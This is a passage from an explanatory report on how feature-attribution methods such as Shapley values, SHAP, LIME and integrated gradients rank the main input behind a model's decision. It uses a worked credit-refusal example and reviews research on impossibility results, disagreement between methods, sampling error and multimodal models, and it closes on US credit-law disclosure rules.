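Bertossi and colleagues' version of responsibility, RESP, also accounts for how common the replacement values are. Suppose that 70 percent of applicants have a long history and, as before, 90 percent have no missed payment and 60 percent have low balances. At the cut-off of 10, changing any one input reverses the decision only if one other input also changes. RESP therefore halves each figure, giving 0.35 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.30 for C. The missed payment ranks first, even though the short history alone could have produced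 the decision.

### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

Watson and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity separately, as probabilities. An input's sufficiency is the probability of a refusal among cases that have the input, and its necessity is the probability of having the input among cases that were refused. The user chooses which cases to count. Suppose that all eight combinations of our three inputs are equally common:

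| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, cut-off 20 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Necessity, cut-off 20 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, cut-off 10 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Necessity, cut-off 10 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

At both cut-offs, whichever inputs have the highest sufficiency also have the highest necessity and the highest decision value. But A's necessity of 1/2 at the cut-off of 20 is misleading. The short history has no effect on that decision, and its necessity is 1/2 only because half of all applicants have a short history. If 90 percent of applicants had one, regardless of their other problems, its necessity would be 0.9.

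Watson and colleagues chose this definition over one based on Pearl's work, which measures how often the outcome disappears when the factor is absent. In their example, half of 100 loan applicants have a college degree, and the lender approves 5 applicants with degrees and 10 without. Only a third of the successful applicants have a degree, so under the chosen definition a degree is largely unnecessary. Under the other definition a degree looks highly necessary, because 80 percent of the applicants without one were refused. But that figure mostly reflects the lender's tendency to refuse nearly everyone, since it also refused 90 percent of the applicants with degrees. Both measures can therefore mislead when an input or an outcome is very common.

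Their software, LENS, partly avoids this problem by starting with sufficiency. It looks for the smallest sets of inputs whose sufficiency exceeds a level the user sets, then reports how many of the relevant outcomes those sets cover. If the user requires certainty, LENS would return the pair B and C at the cut-off of 20. At the cut-off of 10, it would return both A alone and the pair B and C, which together cover every refusal. An explanation in this form doesn't have to pick one set of inputs when either of two sets is enough to produce the same decision.

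Watson and colleagues also show that a Shapley value measures how much an input adds to sufficiency on average. For a yes-or-no decision, the value of a coalition of inputs is the probability that the decision stays the same when we hold those inputs fixed and let the others vary. Averaging the gains over all coalitions can hide which particular set was sufficient. On a German credit dataset and a spam email dataset, they compared the features that SHAP ranked highest with sets of the same size chosen by LENS. The LENS sets were more sufficient at every size from one to nine. LENS had an advantage because it was designed to look for sufficiency, but the result shows that the features with the highest attributions needn't be the ones that are sufficient for the outcome. In our example at the cut-off of 10, the input with the highest attribution for the score, the missed payment, isn't sufficient,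 but the short history is, even though its attribution is the lowest.

### The definitions side by side

The definitions sometimes agree. If our model had no interaction term and the lender refused everyone who scored 10 or more, the short history would win on every row of the table below. It would supply 12 of the 18 points, completely dominate both other inputs, and be both necessary and sufficient for the refusal. With the interaction term, the winners are:

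| Definition of the dominant input | Refusal at 20 or more | Refusal at 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Adds most to a clean file | A | A |
| Lowers the score most when removed | B | B |
| Largest Shapley value of the score (general dominance) | B | B |
| More than half of the score | none | none |
| Conditionally dominates both others | none | none |
| Completely dominates both others | none | none |
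| But-for factor | B and C | none |
| Sufficient alone | none | A |
| Largest Shapley value of the decision | B and C | A |
| Actual cause, in Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions | B and C | A, B and C |
| Highest degree of responsibility | B and C | A, B and C |
| Smallest sufficient sets | B with C | A; B with C |

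## What has been proved about reading a model from its attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many kinds of model, inferring from attributions alone how the output would change if the inputs were different can be no more reliable than guessing. Examples of such inferences are that raising an input with a large positive attribution would raise the score, or that an input with an attribution near zero makes no difference. Someone who sees only the attributions has to make this kind of inference to judge whether an input was necessary or sufficient for a decision, because that depends on what the model would return if some inputs were different.

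### One attribution, opposite models

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, an input's attribution depends only on that input's own term. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose an additive credit model records card use as a percentage of the limit. The applicant is at 80 percent and the baseline is 0 percent. Here are four ways the model might award points for card use, with straight lines between the listed values:

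| Card use | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 70% | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% (applicant) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 15 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Attribution of card use | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Linearity lets us ignore the other inputs, and completeness then makes the attribution equal to the points for 80 percent card use minus the points for 0 percent. Card use therefore has an attribution of 10 in the first three models. But a small increase in card use would raise the applicant's score in Model 1, lower it in Model 2 and leave it unchanged in Model 3. Model 4 behaves exactly like Model 1 near the applicant, but card use has an attribution of zero there.

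If the baseline is a group of people, the attribution is the points at 80 percent minus the group's average points. Bilodeau and colleagues build their proof on this. They choose any behavior in a small range around the applicant's value, then tilt the curve outside that range until the average gives whatever attribution they want.

The theorem is stated in terms of hypothesis tests. A user wants to use attributions to decide which of two behaviors a model has near a particular case, and has a rule for doing so. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right when the model has the first behavior, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the model has the second. Each is measured on the model with that behavior for which the rule does worst. Suppose a rule answers "raising card use raises the score" 90 percent of the time when the attribution is 10, as it is for both Model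 1 and Model 2. The rule is then right about Model 1 90 percent of the time and about Model 2 only 10 percent of the time. For any rule, specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 100 percent, which is the total a coin toss gives.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the applicant's value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interests the user. It also assumes that the user can't rule out models that have the behavior in question near the applicant and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because dividing the attribution by the input's distance from the baseline then gives the slope. Knowing only that the output can't change faster than some fixed rate (a Lipschitz condition) doesn't avoid the problem.

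Earlier results had shown that attributions must mislead in some cases, such as those near the boundary between two decisions, but this theorem applies to any case the user picks. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem means that the values alone couldn't establish this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

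A worst-case result gives little indication of how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered a family of very simple one-input models, such as ax² − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. With a suitable baseline centered on zero, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in 25 to 50 percent of these models.

### Tests on eight datasets

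Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of objects). They trained ten networks per dataset and sampled 20 test cases. On the seven classification datasets, the networks reached average accuracies of 80 to 100 percent.

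The first task was to tell whether raising or lowering an input would give the higher output on average. The second was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input. The researchers found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of each case, with the input changed by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

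For SHAP and integrated gradients, the curves were close to those for random guessing in almost every experiment. Ranges from 1 to 50 percent gave similar results to the 10 percent range. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The first task was harder than it had to be, because the prediction used only the attribution. Even in a linear model where a higher input always raises the output, an input gets a negative attribution if its value is below the baseline. This may be why integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline was the average case than when it set every input to its minimum, since no value can be below the minimum. A user who also checked which side of the baseline the value was on might have done better. The theorem doesn't have this weakness,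 because it also covers rules that use the applicant's values and the baseline.

Some researchers would give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, is neither complete nor linear. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't guarantee that its scores predict the effect of a change. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing that the method computes, so the scores can rank components but can't show that one supplied more than half of the output.

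### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether we can learn anything from an explanation about a model's other outputs that we couldn't work out from the prediction alone. To define informativeness, they compare all the models that fit the user's background knowledge and give the applicant the observed score with the subset that would also produce the same explanation.

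We can then draw a random sample of other people and list the combinations of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for at least one sample size, there is some chance that the second list is shorter than the first. Otherwise it is uninformative. This is a low bar, since an explanation passes even if it only slightly restricts the scores of people very similar to the applicant.

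Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, where depth is the largest number of checks a tree makes before giving its output. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If inputs such as income vary continuously, a randomly drawn person almost never shares a value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a separate tiny box and give each box any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

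The result also holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP recovers each input's exact contribution, relative to the average, in these models. If the curve for card use can be arbitrarily jagged, its height at 80 percent doesn't constrain its height at 81 percent.

SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K endpoints, so a tree of depth 3 has at most eight. When the applicant and the sampled people occupy every endpoint, their scores partly determine the applicant's SHAP values, so those values rule out some combinations of scores.

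It is unclear how much this helps with gradient-boosted credit models. We can rewrite a sum of 500 trees of depth 6 as a single tree, but that tree might be 3,000 levels deep, and a limit that high rules out very little in practice.

Günther and colleagues found a similar pattern for gradients. Gradients are informative if there are limits on both how steep the model can be and how quickly its slope can change, but a limit on steepness alone isn't enough. They didn't prove a corresponding result for SHAP on smooth models.

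The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. Correlated inputs can also make SHAP uninformative for quite simple models. If two inputs always match, changing the model's outputs for mismatched inputs can alter the SHAP values, even though the output for every real person stays the same.

If a lender tells an applicant that the model would have accepted them with a particular lower balance, that fully answers the but-for question about that balance. For deep trees, the explanation is still uninformative in the narrow sense used here, because it reveals the decision for only one other case, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for finding bugs or exploring data, but they recommend adding information about how complex or stable the model is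 when people need to rely on an explanation.

### The dispute over logically irrelevant inputs

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and several co-authors make a stronger criticism. They argue that SHAP can rank inputs in the wrong order even for models small enough to check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this model with two yes-or-no inputs:

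| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both inputs equal 1 in the case to be explained, so the output is 1. Changing x2 does not affect the output as long as x1 stays at 1. Changing x1 to 0 would raise the output to 1.5. But x1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and x2 gets 0.25.

The average output is 0.75 when all four combinations are equally likely. Fixing x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing x2 then adds nothing. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing x1 then lowers it by 0.25. The two effects of x1 cancel out. A single baseline doesn't necessarily help. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, x1 gets an attribution of 0.5 and x2 gets 1.

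The group calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set of inputs. Here the one such set contains only x1, so x2 is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four inputs in which the output is 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and changing x1 would not change it. Yet x1 has the SHAP value of largest magnitude, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. They argue that x1 plays no part in this case in either direction, so its positive value cannot be read as a reason against an output of 0.

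They also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four inputs:

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input ranks above a relevant one | 62% | 10% |
| A relevant input gets exactly zero | 12% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The middle column overstates how common the problem is among individual predictions, because each function has 16 cases and counts if even one is bad. Most of these functions are also unlike anything a lender would train. Still, the problem extends beyond yes-or-no outputs, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports it even when the output cannot change abruptly.

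One objection is that Shapley values for models can be defined in other ways. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that its definition is well established and that the counterexamples are very numerous, but neither point shows that other definitions fail. In later work, the group largely accepts the objection. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function rather than to Shapley values as such, and Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement based on sufficient sets. For instance, if a coalition has value 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0 in the two-input model.

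The SHAP values correctly describe how the average output changes as we fix the inputs in different orders, but they don't show which input this output depended on. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish an input that never affects the output from one that has no effect near a particular case. The null player axiom guarantees a zero only for the first kind. Since x2 affects the output when x1 is 0, the axiom doesn't require its SHAP value to be zero.

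Logical relevance is also a limited test of dominance, because an input is either relevant or not. At a cut-off of 20, the short history is irrelevant to our applicant's refusal, despite its 12 points. The missed payment and the high balances are both relevant, but relevance doesn't rank them. At a cut-off of 10, all three are relevant.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a related criticism, that Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign importance to suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical link to the outcome but help a model interpret other inputs, as knowing whether a patient ate breakfast helps it interpret a blood test for diabetes. This is a problem for someone studying diabetes, but less so for someone asking which inputs the model used, because the model does use suppressor variables.

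### What the largest attribution allows us to conclude

A correctly computed attribution is still true despite these results. The missed payment's Shapley value is 16, the largest of the three. The difficulty is in inferring from "this input has the largest attribution" that "changing this input would change the result".

That step is partly valid in additive models. With a single baseline, an input's attribution equals exactly how much the score would fall if that input were set to its baseline value. Replacing the input with the largest positive attribution would therefore lower the score most. This holds even if the curve is jagged, because only its heights at the applicant's value and at the baseline matter. In the card-use example, each of the first three models would lower the score by exactly 10 points if card use fell from 80 percent to zero. But the attribution doesn't determine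 the effect of a fall to 70 percent, which would lower the score by 5 in Model 1 and raise it by 5 in Model 2. In a linear model it does, because one slope applies to every change.

Whether the decision would also change still depends on the score and the cut-off. When inputs interact, an input's attribution can differ even from the change in score caused by removing it. For example, the missed payment's attribution is 16, but removing it lowers the score by 28.

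Correlated inputs cause a different problem for claims about the main factor in general rather than in one particular model. When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones and rank them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete (ordering every pair of inputs). Averaging over many models makes the ranking more stable, but correlated inputs may end up tied.

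### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can change an input and see what happens, so they don't need to infer its behavior from attributions. For our applicant, three extra runs, each omitting a different input, are enough to identify the but-for factors.

Testing a model by replacing its inputs takes few extra runs if each input has one agreed replacement. A model with 17 inputs needs 17 extra runs to test each input alone and another 136 to test every pair. Averaging over replacements drawn from 100 people would take 1,700 runs for the single inputs, compared with about 13 million for exact Shapley values using a group of the same size.

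The cost rises steeply if the question is whether any change within some range would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues analyze a simple method that tries random changes and reports an effect if any of them moves the output. To guarantee anything, the user has to know a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the inputs can move by up to δ and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε in the output, the chance of missing it after n runs is

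(1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p)^n

where p is the number of inputs that vary together. The method never reports an effect that isn't there.

The paper's example has ten inputs that can each move by 5 percent, a limit of L = 1, and a 1 percent change in the output to detect. An estimated 20,000 or so runs detect such a change more than 90 percent of the time, and the formula gives about 22,000. But the formula doesn't cover the case where the output moves only in a corner of the tested range, which random changes are less likely to hit. In that case, the 2 in the formula disappears and the number of runs rises to about 22 million. For a single input, 5 to 11 runs are enough.

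Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing the runs can do much better in the worst case unless we know more about the model. If the model is a shallow tree, for example, we can read off the thresholds at which the output changes and test on either side of each.

Like Shapley values, direct queries depend on the choice of replacement values and can involve unrealistic combinations of inputs. They also require access to the model, so an applicant who has only a refusal letter would need the lender to run them and report the results.

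## How reliably attributions pick the top input in tests

People who work with attributions mostly look at the top features first. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 called the top features "the most critical piece of information" they rely on. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where one explanation counted a bankruptcy toward the denial and another counted it against.

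### Agreement between methods

Two explanations can agree by one measure and disagree by another. For our applicant, adding each input alone to a clean file ranks short history (A) first, missed payment (B) second and high balances (C) third, while Shapley values give the order B, C, A. Feature agreement, one of Krishna and colleagues' measures, is the share of the top k inputs that two lists have in common. Here it is 0 for the top input, 1/2 for the top two and 1 for all three. Rank agreement also requires the shared inputs to have the same position in both lists, so it is 0 for every k.

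Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, plain gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME. (LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on random variations of a case, and uses the linear model's coefficients as attributions.) One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. In that test, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. The methods agreed more often about the highest positions than about lower ones.

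Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of seven inputs, and two random lists of five would share 71 percent of their inputs on average.

For a model that classified news sentences, most pairs of attribution methods had rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or individual pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME shared 95 percent of their top regions, while the pixel rankings from two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

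The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used explanation methods, and asked which they would trust. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. A party that supplies its own explanations can influence what those explanations show.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only when the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of changing the inputs. A plain gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while KernelSHAP compares the case with a reference group. There is little reason to expect the two to rank inputs the same way, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that either method has failed.

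Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. Shapley values and integrated gradients both rank the missed payment first for our applicant, but only because both split the joint points equally.

### Reasons for credit denials

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools that lenders can use to find reasons for refusals. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) trained several models on real US credit records. They selected 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10 percent and treated them as refused. Five companies' tools and four open-source ones each picked four inputs as drivers of each refusal.

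Nobody knew which inputs had actually driven the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would accept that person. If the four inputs drove the refusal, the model should rarely accept the match. In the second, they changed the four inputs in a favorable direction and checked whether the model would now accept the original applicant.

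| How the tool chose four inputs | Complex models: similar applicants accepted | Complex models: accepted after changes | Logistic regression: similar applicants accepted | Logistic regression: accepted after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used the largest positive SHAP values did much better than chance, while LIME did little better. On logistic regression, LIME did much better than chance and beat SHAP on the second test.

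Two other tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values. With one of them, the complex models accepted 24 percent of similar applicants, against at most 6 percent with any tool that used the largest positive values. This is probably because an input with a large absolute value may have helped the applicant. The result supports the earlier suggestion that a definition of dominance for refusals should consider only inputs that raised the risk score.

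Even the best tools didn't find inputs that dominated the complex models' decisions. After the researchers changed all four named inputs, the models still refused about 87 percent of applicants. These models used hundreds of inputs, many of them correlated. Blattner and colleagues conclude that the full effect appears only when correlated inputs change together. Some applicants were also so far above the cut-off that no small set of changes would have got them approved.

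The study scored sets of four inputs, so it doesn't show how often the top-ranked input was right. Its closest test was whether changing the top two inputs lowered the predicted risk more than changing the third and fourth. All the SHAP tools passed this test on the researchers' complex models. But on five models the companies had built, the top two inputs had the larger effect only 50 to 78 percent of the time, and a random order would give about 50 percent.

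The tools also often picked different inputs. On the complex models, two tools that both used the largest positive SHAP values shared 1.8 of their four inputs on average, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Grouping the inputs into 14 broad categories, such as credit use and loan balance, raised the overlap between the SHAP tools to 2.25. But coarser categories raise the overlap almost automatically. With only four categories, based on the type of loan, the overlap was 2.4 out of four even for the LIME tools.

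### Sampling error

Because most programs estimate Shapley values by sampling, the top input can also change between runs of the same program. Suppose a program draws 100 random orderings for each input in our credit model. The missed payment adds 4 points in about half of its orderings and 28 in the rest, while the high balances add 2 in about half of theirs and 26 in the rest. The true Shapley values are 16 for the missed payment and 14 for the high balances, but the high balances would get the higher estimate in about one run in nine.

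Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether the input with the highest estimate really has the highest Shapley value. An ordinary one-sided test would be too lenient, because the program chooses the leader after seeing the estimates, and the leader is often an input whose estimate happened to come out too high. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the corrected test amounts to halving the permitted error rate. The number of samples per input at which a given lead would just pass is

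n = (z / gap)² × (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two inputs' sampled contributions, and z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5 percent. In our example, both standard deviations are 12 and the gap is 2, so n is about 277. If the gap were 1 point, it would take four times as many.

Goldwasser and Hooker tried the test on a neural network trained on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They explained the network's prediction for each of 30 applicants 50 times. At the 5 percent error rate, the test couldn't confirm the top input for more than a quarter of the applicants. The top input may still have been correct in those cases, but the sample was too small to rule out another input.

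More computation can often resolve doubt about which inputs rank highest. Goldwasser and Hooker wrote programs that keep sampling until the top ranks pass the test or the program reaches a set limit on samples. One concentrates on the inputs whose order is unclear. On a dataset about people's incomes, it needed only its first 100 samples to identify marital status as the top input, because the lead was so large.

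More samples can't separate two Shapley values that are equal, such as those of the missed payment and the high balances when we explain the refusal at a cut-off of 20. With enough samples, even a lead of a hundredth of a point would pass the test, so passing confirms which Shapley value is largest, but the lead may be too small to matter.

### Accurate models with different top inputs

Two models can make the same decision about someone while attributions pick a different main input for each. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured it by training four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared their SHAP rankings only for cases where all five models made the same prediction.

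The two models had different sets of top three inputs in 77 percent of the comparisons, and shared none of the three in 8 percent. On the COMPAS data, XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and the logistic regression both rated some defendants high-risk. For these defendants, the leading input was prior convictions in XGBoost, with 38 percent of the attribution, and age in the logistic regression, with 42 percent.

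The 77 percent figure overstates disagreement about the top input, because it includes pairs of models that differed only in third place. The models also differed slightly in accuracy, averaging 79 percent for logistic regression and 82 to 83 percent for the others. Thackshanaramana used different SHAP software for the two kinds of model, which may account for some of the disagreement. With SHAP, the average rank correlation between two tree-based models was 0.26 higher than between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the difference was only 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller difference to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike.

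Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement, partly because XGBoost models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings. This is weak evidence, because XGBoost doesn't randomly sample its training data by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again. Neural networks varied much more, with rank correlations below 0.5 in 34 percent of comparisons between two networks.

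*CASHomon Sets* (2026) also found large differences within a single set of similarly accurate models. In most of them, an input about prior offenses had either almost no importance or almost the maximum. The paper measured importance across a whole dataset by shuffling an input's values and checking how much worse the model's predictions became. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a similar finding from cancer data. Different kinds of classifier reached similar accuracy with very different top-ranked genes, and lower-ranked genes could predict about as well as the top-ranked ones.

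These differences matter less for explaining one lender's refusal than for general claims, such as that prior convictions are the main reason a defendant is likely to reoffend. Thackshanaramana suggests checking such claims by averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. Another model's explanation agreed 89 percent of the time when the average was above 0.7, but only 34 percent of the time when it was below 0.5.

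### Simulations with a known answer

When rankings disagree, researchers can find out which is right by building a model or dataset in which they know what matters. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues in which LIME and SHAP tended to give the top rank to a word that contributed nothing to the prediction.

*Feature salience* (2026) tested image classifiers on pictures with added watermarks. A feature's visibility affected its attribution more than its usefulness for the task did. Whether the watermark was informative during training explained at most 3 percent of the variation in its measured importance. When the researchers inverted the colors, so that watermarks lowered pixel values instead of raising them, most methods gave the watermarked areas less importance instead of more. An attribution can therefore be high partly because of how the image encodes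 brightness.

Even in a simulation, the right answer depends on what importance means. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate this with an outcome equal to Z × W plus random noise, where Z and W are independent. A third input, Q, is correlated with Z but has no effect of its own. If the correlation is 0.8, the importance of each input, as a share of the variance that the three can explain together, is:

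| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the input predicts by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What it adds once the others are known | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Z and W have identical roles in the formula. W comes out well ahead on the last two measures only because Q can partly replace Z and nothing can replace W. An analyst who saw W ranked first might wrongly conclude that it had a stronger effect than Z.

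Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used these definitions to test tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models that make predictions for a new table by using its labeled rows as context instead of training on them. They compared two such models with three kinds of boosted trees and a linear model in 48 simulated settings, with 50 datasets for each. The settings differed in the number of inputs, the amount of data, the correlations and the shape of the relationship.

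The two foundation models had the clearest advantage when an input's importance was defined as how well it predicts the outcome by itself. On nonlinear data, they correctly identified 94 and 91 percent of the important inputs on average, compared with 77 to 85 percent for the boosted trees. Part of this gap may come from the test, because the boosted trees predicted from one input using settings tuned for all of them.

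The results were closer for Shapley importance. On nonlinear data, the foundation models' rankings had correlations of 0.80 and 0.81 with the true ranking, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for the boosted trees. In tests with 50 inputs, some highly correlated pairs, and an outcome that depended only on interactions, the boosted trees did better at finding the inputs that added something once the others were known. Even with the larger amount of data, they found 75 percent of these inputs, while the foundation models found 67 and 57 percent.

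These rankings are reasonably good, but they concern importance across a population, not the reasons for one person's result. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also gave every term in their formulas the same coefficient, so they didn't build in a clearly dominant input, and their results don't show how often a method would find one.

### Text and video in multimodal models

Some claims of dominance concern whole types of input. Researchers have suspected that vision language models rely mostly on the text when they answer questions about videos. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used Shapley values to test this on six models, with 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets.

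They treated each video frame and each word, number or punctuation mark as one input. They removed a frame by setting all its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with a blank space. A coalition's value was the model's raw score for the correct answer's letter. Exact calculation was impossible with up to 180 frames and often more than 100 words, so they estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 coalitions.

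Pollard and Wray then divided the inputs into the video, the question and the answer options. They calculated each part's share by summing the absolute values of its attributions and dividing by the same sum for all the inputs. In two of the question sets, EgoSchema and HD-EPIC, the question and answer options together made up 64 to 91 percent of the total for every model.

They also removed each part completely and measured how often the models still chose the right answer. These are the EgoSchema results for the two most accurate models, LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, which originally got 72 and 70 percent right:

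| Part of the input | LLaVA-Video: share | LLaVA-Video: accuracy change when removed | VideoLLaMA3: share | VideoLLaMA3: accuracy change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15% | −26 points | 30% | −26 points |
| Question | 15% | +4 points | 14% | −6 points |
| Answer options | 70% | −58 points | 56% | −48 points |

The answer options ranked first on both measures for both models, as expected, since a model can hardly pick the right letter without seeing what the letters stand for. The measures agreed less on the other inputs. For LLaVA-Video, the video and the question had equal shares of the attribution, but removing the video lowered accuracy by 26 points, while removing the question had no effect. The video's share was twice as high for VideoLLaMA3, but removing the video lowered accuracy by the same amount. Changes of a few points mean little, since 4 points is only two of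 the 50 questions.

The two measures can differ because a part can change the score for the correct answer without changing which answer the model picks. Pollard and Wray's shares also ignore signs, so effects in opposite directions don't cancel, as in the earlier example of the steady job. Sampling errors don't cancel either, which tends to inflate the share of whichever part has the most inputs.

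Treating the video, the question and the answer options as three single inputs would avoid both problems and require only eight coalitions per question. The results could still differ from the sum of the individual attributions because of the grouping effect described earlier.

Pollard and Wray also compared the average attribution per frame with the average per word, since the numbers of frames and words differ. On this measure, a frame usually counted for much less than a word in models that accept long videos. But neighboring frames often show nearly the same thing, so the attribution may be split among them. On EgoSchema, the video's share of the total attribution was 11 percent for VideoLLaMA2, which used 16 frames, and 12 percent for LongVA, which used 128. Its share of the per-input averages was 30 percent for VideoLLaMA2 and only 7 percent for LongVA. A low average per frame is therefore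 poor evidence that a model ignores the video.

The rankings of individual frames were also hard to interpret. Pollard and Wray asked another model, Gemini, to rank the frames by how much they mattered for answering each question, and its rankings barely correlated with the Shapley rankings. Gemini's rankings may be wrong, but the frames ranked highest by Shapley value often looked irrelevant to the researchers too.

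Some of the text's dominance came from the tests rather than the models. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong answers to each question, the average attribution per input rose for the video and the question and fell for the answer options. Removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema by 40 points with ten extra answers, compared with 26 points without them. The evidence supports the claim that text received most of the attribution on these multiple-choice questions. However, a model that relies on the answer options in a five-option test may rely much more on the video when the options are harder to tell apart.

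## Laws that require the main reasons or their weights

Refused applicants usually can't run the lender's model, so what they learn about the refusal depends on what the law makes the lender disclose. US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. EU data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In Germany, a court ordered a credit bureau to disclose how it weighs the criteria that influence a score "most strongly", but a higher court found that wording too vague. Applying any of these phrases requires some measure of importance, and only the US rules include anything like a method for calculating it.

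### Principal reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to reasons. Regulation B requires the lender's statement of those reasons to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", according to the text quoted on the compliance forum BankersOnline. It isn't enough for the lender to write that the applicant's score was too low or that the refusal was based on internal policy.

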